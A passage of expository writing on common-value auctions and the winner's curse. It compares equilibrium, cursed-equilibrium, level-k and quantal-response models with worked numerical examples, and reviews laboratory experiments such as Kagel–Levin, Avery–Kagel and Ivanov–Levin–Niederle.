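The four signals fall at random in an interval $24 wide, centered on the object's value. On average they divide it into five equal gaps of $4.80. The highest signal is therefore $7.20 above the value on average, and the second-highest is $2.40 above it. If bidders take an amount d off their signals, the average price is the average value plus $2.40 minus d, so

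average value = average price + d − $2.40.

The table applies this to a series of auctions with an average price of $100.

| Rule that everyone follows | Signal behind a $100 bid | Average value if the average price is $100 | Winner's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | $106.00 | $103.60 | $3.60 |
| Half cursed (χ = 0.5) | $103.00 | $100.60 | $0.60 |
| Fully cursed, or random level 1 | $100.00 | $97.60 | −$2.40 |
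| Random level 2, or truthful level 1 | $108.00 | $105.60 | $5.60 |
| Truthful level 2 | about $93.55 | about $91.15 | about −$8.85 |

From the same prices, an analyst who assumes equilibrium concludes that winners made a comfortable profit, while one who assumes full cursedness concludes that they lost money. Their estimates of the average value differ by $6, half the maximum signal error of $12.

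The two level-2 rows give values $14.45 apart, one above the equilibrium value and one below it. An analyst who knows that bidders reason two steps ahead can therefore infer very little about their values unless she also knows what level-0 behavior their reasoning starts from.

The level-k rows are also a bit artificial because they put every bidder at the same level. Crawford and Iriberri expect a mixture of types, and a random level-2 bidder believes that everyone else is at level 1, so if all the bidders were at level 2, they would all be wrong about each other. If each auction instead has two bidders at random level 1 and two at random level 2, the second-highest bid may not come from the second-highest signal, since a level-1 bidder can outbid a level-2 bidder whose signal is up to $8 higher. An average price of $100 then implies an average value of about $101.31. This is slightly below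 the midpoint between the values for all level-1 bidders ($97.60) and all level-2 bidders ($105.60), because level-1 bidders set the price more than half the time.

### First-price auctions

In the first-price version, a bid of $100 implies a signal of about $112 in equilibrium, $109 with half cursedness and $106 with full cursedness. The winner's signal is $7.20 above the value on average, so if the average winning bid is $100, the average value is about $104.80 in equilibrium and $98.80 with full cursedness. Because the winner pays her own bid, the analyst who assumes equilibrium again infers an average profit, of about $4.80, and the analyst who assumes full cursedness infers an average loss, of about $1.20.

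These signals are approximate because the exact bid formulas contain an extra term for signals near the bottom of the range. This term is $4.80 when the signal is $12 above the object's lowest possible value, but only about 9 cents when the signal is $36 above it. Crawford and Iriberri ignore the term, as other researchers have.

In the first-price auction, the analyst can split the calculation into two steps, which shows where the models differ. A bidder shades her bid partly to leave herself a profit. Here that part of the shading is a/N, or $6, for both equilibrium and cursed bidders, since both know how high their rivals tend to bid. Adding it back to a bid of $100 gives $106 for any χ. An analyst who thought this was a private-value auction would stop there and report that the bidder values the object at $106.

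With common values, the analyst still has to interpret the $106 inferred from the bid. In equilibrium, it is the value conditional on just winning for a bidder whose signal is $112. Under full cursedness, it is the value without any adjustment for winning, for a bidder whose signal is $106. The distribution of bids supports the $106 figure, but the signal inferred from it depends entirely on the assumed degree of cursedness, χ.

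For level-k bidders, even the first step requires an assumption, because they are wrong about how high their rivals bid. If a random level-1 bidder bids $100, her signal is $106 if she expects rivals' bids to fall within $24 of it, but $103 if she expects them to fall within $12. The inference for a random level-2 bidder, which differed from the equilibrium one by $2 in the second-price auction, is now almost exactly the same, at $112.

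All these calculations use the number of bidders, the width of the interval and the even spread of signals within it, which are known in the laboratory. Analysts of real auctions have to estimate or assume most of this. Athey and Haile (2002) found in *Identification of Standard Auction Models* that a common-value model generally cannot be identified from the data for some types of auction, and can be identified for others only under stringent conditions on the structure of demand and the kind of data available. Their work concerns bidders who play equilibrium strategies, so identification is even harder if χ is also unknown.

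### When a bid leads back to many signals

The Kagel–Levin design is unusually easy to analyze because each model's bidding rule can be inverted to infer a signal from a bid. This isn't always possible in Avery and Kagel's auction, where two bidders have signals between 1 and 4 and the object is worth their sum. A bid of 6 implies a signal of 3 in equilibrium and 3.5 under full cursedness, but a random level-2 bidder would never bid 6. She bids 6.5 for every signal above 2.5, so a bid of 6.5 doesn't narrow her signal any further than that. A bid of 7.5 would imply a signal of 3.75 in equilibrium, but under full cursedness it would require a signal of 5, which is above the maximum of 4.

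A mixture of types has a similar effect. Suppose that three quarters of the bidders in the four-bidder example are at random level 1, the rest are at random level 2, and all signals around $100 are equally likely. A bidder who bids $100 then has a signal of $100 with probability 0.75 and a signal of $108 with probability 0.25. The average signal is $102, but neither type would bid $100 with that signal.

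In QRE every bid leads back to many signals, because a bidder with any signal might make any bid. The analyst has to use Bayes' rule:

Pr(x|b) = p(x) · Pr(b|x) / Σz p(z) · Pr(b|z).

Here p(x) is the probability of signal x before anyone sees the bid, and the sum runs over all possible signals z. Pr(b|x) comes from the logit formula. If a signal makes many other bids as attractive as the one she made, the normalizing sum in that formula's denominator lowers Pr(b|x), so the bid is weaker evidence for that signal.

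In the simplest case, the bidder has one of two equally likely signals, and the normalizing sums are the same for both. Suppose the observed bid has an expected payoff $2 higher under one signal than under the other. The odds in favor of that signal are then exp(2λ) to 1. At λ = 1 they are about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 0.88. At λ = 0.1 they are about 1.2 to 1, a probability of 0.55, which is barely above the initial 0.5. An analyst can therefore infer much more about the signal from a careful bidder's bid (high λ) than from a careless bidder's (low λ).

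Payoff differences in auctions are often much smaller than $2. In the four-bidder second-price auction, if the rivals bid as in equilibrium, a bidder with a signal of $112 should bid $106. If she bids $100 instead, she loses about 33 cents of expected profit. A bidder with a signal of $100 should bid $94, and bidding $100 costs her only about 1.4 cents, even though she is also $6 away from her best bid. The overbidder wins a few extra auctions at prices close to the object's value, whereas the underbidder misses auctions that would have made money.

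If those two signals are equally likely beforehand, the lower one is more likely after a bid of $100, with probability 0.58 at λ = 1 and 0.96 at λ = 10. The normalizing sums are equal here because the expected payoff depends only on the gap between the bid and the signal, as long as the signal is well inside the range. The most likely signal is still $106, the same as in equilibrium. But at λ = 1 it is hardly more likely than $100, so an analyst who reports only the most likely signal hides most of her uncertainty, which is skewed toward lower signals.

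These figures are for a noisy bidder who faces error-free rivals. In a full QRE the rivals are noisy too, so the analyst must solve for everyone's bids at each λ before applying Bayes' rule. The rivals' noise also changes which signal most likely lies behind a bid. If rivals bid completely at random, the best bid is the full signal, and the most likely signal behind a bid of $100 is $100, as under full cursedness. There is also no fixed amount to add to the average price, because a bidder with a low signal may set the price or even win.

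The probabilities also depend on the logit formula. Haile and colleagues showed how much QRE can explain when the errors are unrestricted, and without restrictions an analyst could assign very different probabilities to the signals behind a bid.

### Signal, expected value, profit and utility

An analyst who reports a bidder's "payoff" might mean any of four things. The first is the signal, the clue the bidder started with. The second is the object's expected value, given the signal and anything else the analyst takes into account, such as the fact that the bidder won. The third is realized profit, the object's actual value minus the price. The fourth is utility, which is how much the bidder cares about the outcome and may include things other than money.

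The models in this comparison mostly don't change the bidder's utility function. Crawford and Iriberri define a winner's payoff as the value minus the price, and they leave out attitudes to risk and any pleasure in winning to see how much level-k can explain without them. An analyst who switches from equilibrium to cursed equilibrium changes her estimate of the signal, and with it the expected value and profit, but she learns nothing new about what the bidder wants.

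If bidders are fully rational but winning is worth an extra $6 to each of them, the equilibrium bid in the four-bidder second-price auction becomes v(x,x) + 6. This equals x, which is exactly what fully cursed bidders would bid. The table compares three explanations of a winning bid of $100, each assuming that all bidders are of the same kind.

| | Equilibrium | Fully cursed | Equilibrium with a $6 pleasure in winning |
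|---|---|---|---|
| Signal, and value it suggests by itself | $106.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| Average value, given that she won | $98.80 | $92.80 | $92.80 |
| Average price | $95.20 | $95.20 | $95.20 |
| Average profit she expects if she wins | $3.60 | $4.80 | −$2.40 |
| Actual average profit | $3.60 | −$2.40 | −$2.40 |
| Actual average utility, in dollars | $3.60 | −$2.40 | $3.60 |

The second row uses a formula from Kagel, in which the object is worth $7.20 less on average than the highest of four signals. The last two columns have the same signal, value, price and loss, but differ in whether the bidder expects the loss and whether she minds it. A fully cursed bidder expects to make $4.80, so a warning would help her. The other bidder knowingly pays $2.40 for the pleasure of winning and doesn't need one.

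In the laboratory, realized profit is the only quantity that doesn't depend on these assumptions, because the experimenter knows the value and the price. An analyst who doesn't know the value has to infer profit too, and her estimate depends on what she assumes about all the bidders, not just the winner. A bidder at random level 1 who bids $100 has a signal of $100 whatever her rivals do. But when the average price is $100, the average value is $97.60 if all four bidders are at random level 1, and $101.31 if two of them are at level 2.

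An experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman provides some evidence against pleasure in winning as the main cause of the winner's curse, and Kagel credits it with ruling that explanation out. A buyer made an offer for a firm that was worth 1.5 times as much to her as to its owner, and only the owner knew its value. Eyster and Rabin compare the average offers with the predictions for three ranges of value. In one range, full cursedness raises the predicted offer from 3 to 3.56, and the average offer was 3.78. In another, the predicted offer is 2 with or without cursedness, and the average was 2.03. In the last, full cursedness lowers the predicted offer from 1 to 0.81, and the average was 0.74.

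Enjoyment of winning doesn't easily explain the last result, because a buyer who simply enjoyed winning would have no reason to offer less than a rational buyer who didn't. That enjoyment could still have a smaller effect alongside cursedness. Both departures from equilibrium were somewhat larger than even full cursedness predicts, which Eyster and Rabin take as a sign that their model misses something about behavior in this game.

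Risk aversion may also be part of utility. Crawford and Iriberri remark that theorists don't understand common-value auctions with risk-averse bidders well, so an analyst has no simple correction for it like the $6.

In logit QRE, bid probabilities depend on λ and utility U only through their product λU, so doubling the utility of every outcome and halving λ leaves every probability the same. A careful bidder who cares little about a dollar can therefore have the same bid probabilities as a careless one who cares a lot. Researchers measure U in dollars, which makes λ reflect both how carefully people choose and how much the money matters to them.

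## Which model fits bids in the standard common-value experiments?

No model fits best in every experiment. In the most direct comparison, level-k fits two sets of second-price bids better than cursed equilibrium does, while cursed equilibrium fits a set of first-price bids better. In two of these three datasets, the largest group of people under both models bid as if winning were not bad news about the item's value.

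Such comparisons are possible because an experimenter knows every signal and can therefore work out χ, the degree of cursedness, from the bids.

### Cursedness in Kagel and Levin's auctions

Away from the ends of the range, a cursed bidder in the first-price Kagel–Levin auction bids

x − a/2 + χa(N − 2)/(2N).

Here χ affects only how far a bidder's bids fall below her signals. Eyster and Rabin estimated χ by regressing bids on signals in 15 versions of Kagel and Levin's 1986 experiment. All of the bidders had taken part in at least one earlier session.

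| Bidders | Average χ | Range across versions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.63 | 1.35 to 2.03 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.41 to 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.38 to 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.51 to 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.54 | 0.43 to 0.70 |

With four or more bidders, χ shows no clear trend as group size increases, even though winners' profits fell. This fits cursed equilibrium's explanation of the losses in large groups, which does not require bidders to think differently as groups grow.

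The groups of three bid higher than even full cursedness predicts, perhaps partly because cursedness has a smaller effect on bids in small groups. With a = $36, full cursedness raises the bid by $6 in a group of three and by about $12.86 in a group of seven. If something else raised every bid by $3, the estimate of χ would rise by 0.5 in the group of three but only by 0.23 in the group of seven. Eyster and Rabin note that people overbid in first-price auctions even with private values, and that these estimates don't account for other errors. The estimates below 1 may therefore also include some overbidding unrelated to cursedness.

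### An auction where cursed bidders sometimes bid too little

In *Second‐Price Auctions with Asymmetric Payoffs*, Avery and Kagel (1997) ran the two-bidder auctions in which the prize is worth the sum of the signals. For a bidder with signal x, the equilibrium bid is 2x and the fully cursed bid is x + 2.5. Cursed bidders therefore bid too much when their signal is below 2.5 and too little when it is above 2.5, whereas someone who simply enjoys winning would bid too much at every signal.

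The design also excludes several other explanations. Overconfidence in one's own information can't matter, because each bidder knows her half of the value exactly. Neither risk aversion nor odd beliefs about the distribution of signals changes the equilibrium. If each bidder bids twice her signal, a winner with signal x pays 2y for an object worth x + y, where y is the loser's signal, so her profit of x − y is never negative. To win, the loser would have had to pay more than the object was worth. Neither bidder could have done better with a different bid, whatever her attitude to risk and however likely each signal was.

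Eyster and Rabin concede that they can't rule out one rival explanation, that people in experiments often choose from the middle of the available range. This would also make bids too high at low signals and too low at high ones, but they argue that it can't explain the Kagel–Levin auctions, where people bid too much at all signals.

Avery and Kagel's 23 inexperienced subjects had seven practice auctions and then 18 that counted. Fourteen of the experienced subjects' records cover 24 further auctions, after 25 auctions of practice and play. The lines that best fit their bids are:

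- inexperienced: 2.95 + 1.00x
- experienced: 2.02 + 1.31x

The slope for inexperienced subjects is exactly the slope that full cursedness predicts, and experience moved it about a third of the way toward the equilibrium slope of 2. But at a signal of 2.5, every value of χ predicts a bid of 5, and the fitted lines are about 45 and 30 cents above that, so something besides cursedness was raising bids here too.

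To estimate χ itself, Eyster and Rabin assumed that subjects responded to the bids their rivals really made. They first estimated the average signal behind each possible bid. For any χ, they could then find the bid b that solves

b = x + (1 − χ)E[y | rival bids b] + 2.5χ,

where y is the rival's signal. They chose the χ that made the squared gaps between these predictions and the actual bids as small as possible. The result was 1.48 for inexperienced subjects, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.32 to 1.64, and 0.63 for experienced ones, with an interval of 0.59 to 0.67.

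A χ of 1.48 has no meaning as a degree of cursedness, because a bidder who completely ignores the link between bids and signals has a χ of 1. Of the individual estimates for the 23 inexperienced subjects, only four were between 0 and 1. Two were below 0 and 17 were above 1, including estimates of 666 and 820 with standard errors in the hundreds of thousands. Many subjects had bid more than x + 4, the most the object could be worth, and the model comes close to such bids only with a χ above 1. The experienced subjects bid above x + 4 less often, and eight of the 14 had estimates between 0 and 1.

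Eyster and Rabin still find that any χ above 0 and up to 1 fits both groups better than equilibrium does. Across all the experiments they analyze, which include trading and voting as well as auctions, they report that any χ between 0 and 0.6 fits better than equilibrium, except in one condition of one experiment. When the predicted bid is linear in χ, this requires only that the best-fitting χ be at least 0.3, because the sum of squared errors is a parabola and every value between 0 and twice the best-fitting χ fits better than 0. The result is therefore good evidence against χ = 0 but only weak evidence that the same χ fits everyone.

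Avery and Kagel also ran auctions in which the object was worth more to one of the two bidders. In equilibrium, even a small advantage has a very large effect on bids. The disadvantaged bidder knows that her rival bids high, so winning suggests a lower value for the object, and she bids less. Winning then suggests a higher value to the advantaged bidder, who bids more, and so on. In the experiment, the effect on bids and prices was only proportional to the advantage, and the disadvantaged bidders bid far too much and lost money on average. Fully cursed bidders and random level-1 bidders would both behave much like this, because the advantaged bidder would add her extra value to her usual bid and the other would not change hers.

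### Level-k against cursed equilibrium

Crawford and Iriberri compared the two models on the first five bids of inexperienced subjects in three datasets. One dataset is Avery and Kagel's, and the other two come from first-price and second-price Kagel–Levin auctions.

They assumed that each subject has one type and makes logit errors with her own precision λ. Their level-k model includes random level 0, levels 1 and 2 of both the random and truthful kinds, and a type that bids the equilibrium amount. Their cursed model includes random bidders and eleven values of χ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The table gives each model's log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability density it assigns to the observed bids. Values closer to zero are better. The last column converts the gap in log-likelihood into how much more probable a typical bid is under the better model.

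| Dataset | Subjects | Level-k | Cursed equilibrium | Better model, and margin per bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kagel–Levin, first-price | 51 | −1,658.30 | −1,635.96 | Cursed, 9% |
| Kagel–Levin, second-price | 28 | −918.26 | −950.91 | Level-k, 26% |
| Avery–Kagel, second-price | 23 | −668.23 | −677.65 | Level-k, 9% |

The next table shows how each model divides up the same people.

| | Kagel–Levin, first-price | Kagel–Levin, second-price | Avery–Kagel |
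|---|---|---|---|
| **Level-k model** | | | |
| Random level 0 | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random level 1 | 59% | 21% | 65% |
| Random level 2 or truthful level 1 | 22% | 21% | 9% |
| Truthful level 2 | counted with equilibrium | 32% | 22% |
| Equilibrium | 16% | 25% | 4% |
| **Cursed model** | | | |
| Random bids | 6% | 18% | 13% |
| Fully cursed (χ = 1) | 47% | 18% | 43% |
| Partly cursed | 27% | 46% | 39% |
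| Equilibrium (χ = 0) | 20% | 18% | 4% |

Much of the difference in fit comes from which bids each model allows. In the first-price auction, the level-k model allows only two bids apart from random ones. Random level 1 bids about x − a/N, and all the other types bid about x − a/2. Cursed equilibrium also allows bids between these two, where 14 of the 51 subjects seem to belong. When Crawford and Iriberri restricted cursed equilibrium to χ = 0 and χ = 1, it fit significantly worse.

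In the second-price Kagel–Levin auction, level-k can explain a wider range of bids than cursed equilibrium. Cursed equilibrium only allows bids between the Nash equilibrium bid and the signal, while level-k predicts bids below the Nash equilibrium bid for random level 2 and above the signal for truthful level 2. Some of the subjects' bids were below the Nash equilibrium bid, and some were above the signal.

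### One bid with two labels

The 47 percent of first-price bidders classified as fully cursed (24 subjects) are all among the 59 percent classified as random level 1 (30 subjects), according to the individual estimates in Crawford and Iriberri's supplement. Under the cursed model, four of the other six have an estimated χ between 0.7 and 0.9, one is classified as an equilibrium bidder and one as bidding at random.

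The shares are therefore not evidence that most bidders hold level-1 beliefs. Random level-1 and fully cursed bidders have the same or almost the same optimal bid, so the two types are distinguished by how much they expect an error to cost them. With four bidders in the first-price auction, a random level-1 bidder thinks her bid has about a 5 percent chance of winning, because she expects rivals' bids to range as high as x + a. A fully cursed bidder who makes the same bid correctly expects to win a quarter of the time. The level-1 bidder thus expects errors to cost her less, so a higher λ is needed to explain why she makes so few.

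The first subject on the list shows how large this effect can be. Her five bids give an estimated λ of 99.75 when she is modeled as a level-1 bidder and 16.89 when modeled as a cursed one. The two estimates imply very different levels of care, although her intended bids are the same under both models.

### Bidders who went above their signals

In the second-price Kagel–Levin data, random level 1 accounts for only 21 percent of subjects, compared with 59 to 65 percent in Crawford and Iriberri's other datasets, including a private-value one. The largest group is truthful level 2, with nine subjects (32 percent). They bid above their signals, supposedly because they expected their rivals to bid too cautiously.

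Crawford and Iriberri doubt that explanation. They suspect that these subjects knew they wouldn't have to pay their own bid and underestimated the danger of winning at a price above the object's value. Similar overbidding occurs in second-price auctions with private values, where beliefs about rivals shouldn't affect the bid. If they are right, the level-k model's biggest success comes from a type that really reflects a misunderstanding of the auction rules.

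The cursed model has no type that describes these nine people, who persistently bid above their signals. It classifies five of them as bidding at random, two as fully cursed and two as equilibrium bidders who make errors.

Truthful level 2 is suspect in the Avery–Kagel data for another reason. This type believes that her rival bids either 3.5 or 6.5, so she doesn't care where between those two numbers her own bid falls. The model consequently predicts a band of bids:

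- below 3.5 if her signal is under 1.75
- between 3.5 and 6.5 if it is between 1.75 and 3.25
- above 6.5 if it is over 3.25

The equilibrium bid 2x falls inside the right band at each of these signals. Someone whose bids scatter around the equilibrium can therefore look like a precise truthful level-2 bidder. In the cursed model, the five subjects with this label have a χ of 0.5 or less. When Crawford and Iriberri removed the truthful types, the share of equilibrium bidders rose from 4 to 17 percent.

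### Choices that affect the ranking

Removing the truthful types also cuts level-k's lead over cursed equilibrium, from 32.7 to 10.4 log points in the second-price Kagel–Levin data and from 9.4 to 3.3 in Avery and Kagel's. Level-k still fits best in both, but much of its advantage depends on a second version of level 0. Without that version, the share of random bidders in the second-price Kagel–Levin data rises from zero to 18 percent, which Crawford and Iriberri take as a probable sign that the model is wrong.

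The results also depend on giving each subject her own λ. This stops a few erratic people from distorting everyone else's results, but it means estimating each precision from only five bids. If all subjects of the same type must share one λ, the same models still fit best, but cursed equilibrium's lead in the first-price auctions falls from 22 log points to 3. The shares of each type change more, with random level 1 falling from 59 to 35 percent of first-price subjects and the types that bid approximately as in equilibrium rising from 38 to 65 percent. Whether most of these subjects suffered from the winner's curse therefore depends on an assumption about their errors. Likelihood-ratio tests strongly reject a shared λ, which is a reason to prefer the 59 percent estimate.

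A model with more parameters can fit better just by being more flexible. Crawford and Iriberri correct for this with the Bayesian information criterion, which deducts a penalty for each parameter, and the ranking doesn't change. But their published penalties match base-10 logarithms, whereas the standard formula uses natural logarithms, which make the penalty 2.3 times as large. Recalculating with natural logarithms favors a shared λ for each type in all three datasets. Level-k still scores better than cursed equilibrium in both second-price comparisons, but the first-price comparison is practically a tie, at −1,761.8 for level-k and −1,761.6 for cursed equilibrium.

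Crawford and Iriberri edited 21 of the 510 bids in these datasets. Those bids were too high or too low for any reasonable beliefs to justify, so the researchers moved each one to the nearest justifiable amount. With a separate λ for each subject, this affects only how the people who made those bids are classified. The edit sensibly keeps a few extreme bids from dominating the errors, but it also removes some of the behavior that neither model can explain, such as the bids above x + 4 that helped push Eyster and Rabin's estimates beyond 1.

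### Later experiments

In *Bidding in first-price and second-price interdependent-values auctions*, Turocy and Cason (2015) varied how much a bidder's value depended on her rival's information. They put 192 students into new pairs in each of 40 rounds. The object was worth a weighted average of a bidder's own signal and her rival's, with a weight of zero, a quarter or a half on the rival's. A weight of zero gives private values, and a weight of a half gives a rescaled version of Avery and Kagel's auction. The equilibrium bid is the same function of the signal in all three cases, so equilibrium can't explain a difference in bidding between them. Cursed bidders should respond less to their own signals as the weight on the rival's signal rises.

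Some of the bids changed in this way, but revenue did not follow the cursed prediction. In the first-price auctions, average revenue should rise from £3.40 with private values to £3.80 in the middle case and £4.20 with common values if bidders are fully cursed. The actual averages were £4.66, £4.92 and £4.29. Cursedness can't explain any of the excess revenue with private values, and no constant χ can explain why revenue peaked in the middle case. Turocy and Cason account for this by adding a second bias, in which bidders give too little weight to the money they could have saved by bidding less.

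When they estimated χ for each person alongside this bias and logit errors, the averages ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 across treatments. Few people were near the average, and more than half were at 0 or 1, much like the clusters that Crawford and Iriberri found in the first-price data. Both teams restrict χ to between 0 and 1, so anyone whose bids are best fit by a χ of 2 is also estimated at 1. A single χ of about 0.5 may predict average bids fairly well, but using it to infer signals from bids would give the wrong signals for most individual bidders.

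The effect of experience also differed between the two experiments. Avery and Kagel's subjects had a much lower χ once they were experienced, but the estimates include only 14 experienced subjects, so some of the drop may reflect who took part. In Turocy and Cason's first-price auctions, subjects learned to take more account of the money they could save, but their cursedness hardly changed over 40 rounds, even though the display showed them the other bidder's signal, bid and profit.

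In *Knowing Me, Imagining You*, Breitmoser (2017) reanalyzes data from seven private-value and common-value experiments and finds that a model he calls type projection does better than both cursed equilibrium and level-k. In this model, a bidder puts some weight on the idea that everyone else has the same signal as she does. To the extent that she believes this, she learns nothing new about a common value from beating them, so she overlooks that winning is bad news about it. She also thinks the competition is closer than it is, which makes her bid more in first-price auctions even when values are private.

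Type projection best fit the data used to estimate it and best predicted behavior in other experiments. The full collection includes private-value auctions, where cursedness has no effect, so its success there isn't a pure test of how people handle common values. Breitmoser also traces the conflicting results of earlier studies to their different assumptions about bidders' beliefs: that bidders have naive beliefs, that they expect error-free equilibrium play, or that they correctly anticipate their rivals' errors. He tests these assumptions against the data and finds that inexperienced subjects underestimate how rational others are, though not in the way level-k predicts, and that their beliefs become more accurate with experience.

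## Do bidders overbid because of mistaken beliefs about others?

Mistaken beliefs about rivals seem to cause only some overbidding. People still overbid when they know exactly how their opponent will bid, and even when they have no opponent. Much of the rest seems to come from difficulty with conditional reasoning, that is, working out what winning would imply about the object before knowing who has won.

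Cursed equilibrium and level-k both blame beliefs, so if either is right, correcting what bidders believe about their rivals should correct their bids.

### Why the equilibrium bid takes only two steps

Ivanov, Levin and Niederle (2010), in *Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?*, tested whether mistaken beliefs about others explain overbidding. They used the maximum-value auction, a two-bidder second-price auction in which the object is worth the higher of the two bidders' signals. In equilibrium, each bidder bids their own signal, and they can work this out in two steps without calculating any probabilities.

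She starts by discarding weakly dominated bids, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. A bid equal to her signal x dominates any lower bid. Raising her bid to x changes the outcome only when the rival's bid lies in between, and she then gets an object worth at least x for less than x. A bid of 10 dominates any higher bid, because bidding more only adds wins at prices above 10, and the object is never worth more than that.

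Next, she assumes that her rival has done the same and never bids below their own signal. Bidding more than x instead of x now matters only if the rival's bid, p, is between x and her higher bid. Both signals are then at most p, so the object is worth no more than the price she pays. She can lose money on these extra wins but can't make any, so only a bid of exactly x survives both steps.

Overbidding can therefore pay only if the rival sometimes bids below their signal. Random level-1 and fully cursed bidders both allow for this, and they bid the unadjusted value, r(x), as they do in other second-price auctions.

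When signals are the whole numbers from 0 to 10, the rival's signal is no higher than x with probability (x + 1)/11, and the object is then worth x. Otherwise it is worth the rival's signal, which is equally likely to be any number from x + 1 to 10. These numbers add up to 55 − x(x + 1)/2, so

r(x) = x(x + 1)/11 + [55 − x(x + 1)/2]/11 = (x² + x + 110)/22.

The experiment allowed bids only in whole cents, but this formula rarely gives a whole-cent amount. Costa-Gomes and Shimoji (2015), in *Supplement to "A Comment on 'Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?'"*, show that fully cursed bidders can mix between the two nearest allowed bids. For example, with a signal of 1, r(x) is 5.0909, and they bid 5.09 with probability 10/11 and 5.10 with probability 1/11.

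The last column of the table, from calculations by Camerer and colleagues, shows the best bids against a rival who bids r(x).

| Signal (and equilibrium bid) | Fully cursed or random level-1 bid | Best response to a rival who bids this way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | anything below 5 |
| 2 | 5.27 | anything below 5 |
| 4 | 5.91 | anything below 5 |
| 6 | 6.91 | 5.92 to 6.35 |
| 8 | 8.27 | 7.56 to 8.26 |
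| 10 | 10.00 | 9.10 or more |

### Bidding against oneself

Ivanov and colleagues ran the auction with 134 students at Ohio State University. In part I, each student bid in 11 auctions against randomly chosen partners and received each signal from 0 to 10 once. The students learned nothing about the results until the experiment ended.

In part II, each student bid in 11 more auctions against a computer that copied her own bids from part I. For example, if the computer observed a signal of 4, it made the same bid the student had made with that signal, according to the instructions printed in the *Supplement to "Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?"* (2010).

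There were three treatments:

- In the Baseline treatment (62 subjects), people had to remember their earlier bids.
- In the ShowBidFn treatment (46 subjects), the experimenters showed them those bids.
- In the MinBid treatment (26 subjects), nobody could bid below their signal in either part.

Ivanov and colleagues assume that people's beliefs are at least consistent with these known facts. Someone who overbid at every signal in part I knows in part II that her opponent never bids below its signal, so she should bid less. In the MinBid treatment, overbidding should be rarer and smaller from the start, because everyone knows that underbidding is impossible.

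The experiment supported neither prediction. Ivanov and colleagues counted a bid as an overbid if it was more than 0.25 above the signal but no higher than 10. They classified anyone who overbid at least six times out of 11 as an Overbidder. The last two rows of the table cover only people who were Overbidders in both parts. One experimental unit was worth 50 cents.

| | Baseline | ShowBidFn | MinBid |
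|---|---|---|---|
| Overbidders in part I | 25 of 62 | 18 of 46 | 19 of 26 |
| Of these, still Overbidders in part II | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| Of these, mostly bid their signal or less in part II | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Part II bids that were best responses | 23% | 15% | 19% |
| Average expected profit given up in part II, in units | 5.62 | 6.60 | 5.40 |

The median bids of people who remained Overbidders did not fall. In part I, 60.5 percent of bids in the MinBid treatment were overbids, compared with 42.8 percent in the other two treatments combined. Ivanov and colleagues think the share was higher mainly because the rules prevented underbidding. The average size of the overbids was almost the same.

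Many subjects also made bids that no sensible belief could justify. In part I of the Baseline treatment, about 31 percent of subjects made a weakly dominated bid, either well below their signal or above 10, in at least six of the 11 auctions.

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that their results cast serious doubt on belief-based explanations of how people bid in an unfamiliar auction. They allow three exceptions. People might follow a fixed rule of thumb that only looks like a best response to beliefs. They might overlook the link between bids and signals to the same degree in every treatment, even when the bids are their own. Or cursed equilibrium might describe a failure to update on winning, although its formal definition assumes that players update perfectly given their beliefs.

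These are large exceptions. A bidder who always bids what her own signal suggests would bid r(x), which is also the fully cursed bid, in every treatment.

### Costa-Gomes and Shimoji's objections

Costa-Gomes and Shimoji (2015), in *A Comment on "Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?"*, argue that this conclusion comes from misusing theory and that belief-based models are compatible with some of the observations.

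One objection is that subjects in part II face a one-person decision problem rather than a game, because the computer follows a known program. Level-k theory describes what people believe about other players, and Camerer and colleagues agree that it doesn't apply there.

However, Ivanov and colleagues' prediction doesn't depend on the whole theory. A bidder who knows exactly how the computer will bid, and who always makes the best bid given her beliefs, should make the best bid against it. But that bid is often different from her signal.

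Suppose a subject bid r(x) in part I. Her best responses in part II are in the last column of the earlier table. With a signal from 0 to 4, she can't win at a profit, so any bid low enough to lose is a best response, whether it is zero or 4.99. With a signal of 6 or 7, she can bid 6.35 or 7.54. These seven bids are all best responses and lower than her bids in part I, but she would still count as an Overbidder under Ivanov and colleagues' definition.

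The Overbidder label also covers people who did not overbid at every signal. Someone who bid 6 at every signal was classified as an Overbidder because 6 is well above the six signals from 0 to 5. In part II, the computer always bids 6 against her, so she can't infer its signal from its bid. If her own signal is 5, the object is worth 6.36 on average, so her best response is to bid more than 6. The two-step argument for bidding one's signal fails here because the computer bids below its signal whenever that signal is above 6.

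Ivanov and colleagues partly anticipated this. They noted that overbidding in part II can be a best response, and they checked the bids against what each subject had done in part I. Only 15 to 23 percent of the bids were best responses to that behavior. But these percentages cover only subjects who kept overbidding, and leave out those who switched to bidding their signal or less.

Costa-Gomes and Shimoji also object to how Ivanov and colleagues classified subjects. Camerer and colleagues report that Costa-Gomes and Shimoji used a broader definition of an overbidder and found that this group clearly overbid in part II at only four of the 11 signals. Camerer and colleagues consider the broader definition sensible. The result makes the claim of persistent overbidding much weaker.

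The original conclusion therefore survives only in part. Belief-based models don't generally predict that overbidders will switch to bidding their signals in part II, so the fact that most didn't is not strong evidence against those models. But many people failed to make the best bid against a strategy they had chosen themselves a few minutes earlier, even when they could see it. Mistaken beliefs about strangers can't explain that. (Camerer and colleagues argue that noisy choice can.)

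The first objection doesn't apply to the MinBid results from part I because the opponents were people. But overbidding costs nothing against someone who bids exactly their signal, so a subject who expected her partner to play the equilibrium had no financial reason not to overbid. The treatment also had only one session, with 26 people. Its results are some evidence against a belief-based explanation, but they are hardly decisive.

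### Overbidding without an opponent

In *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, Charness and Levin (2007) removed the opponent from the takeover game, in which a buyer bids for a company whose value only the owner knows. They turned it into a card game for one person. The computer displayed 100 cards face down, numbered from 0 to 99. A subject named a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least as high as the number on the card, she paid her bid and received 1.5 times the number. Otherwise no money changed hands.

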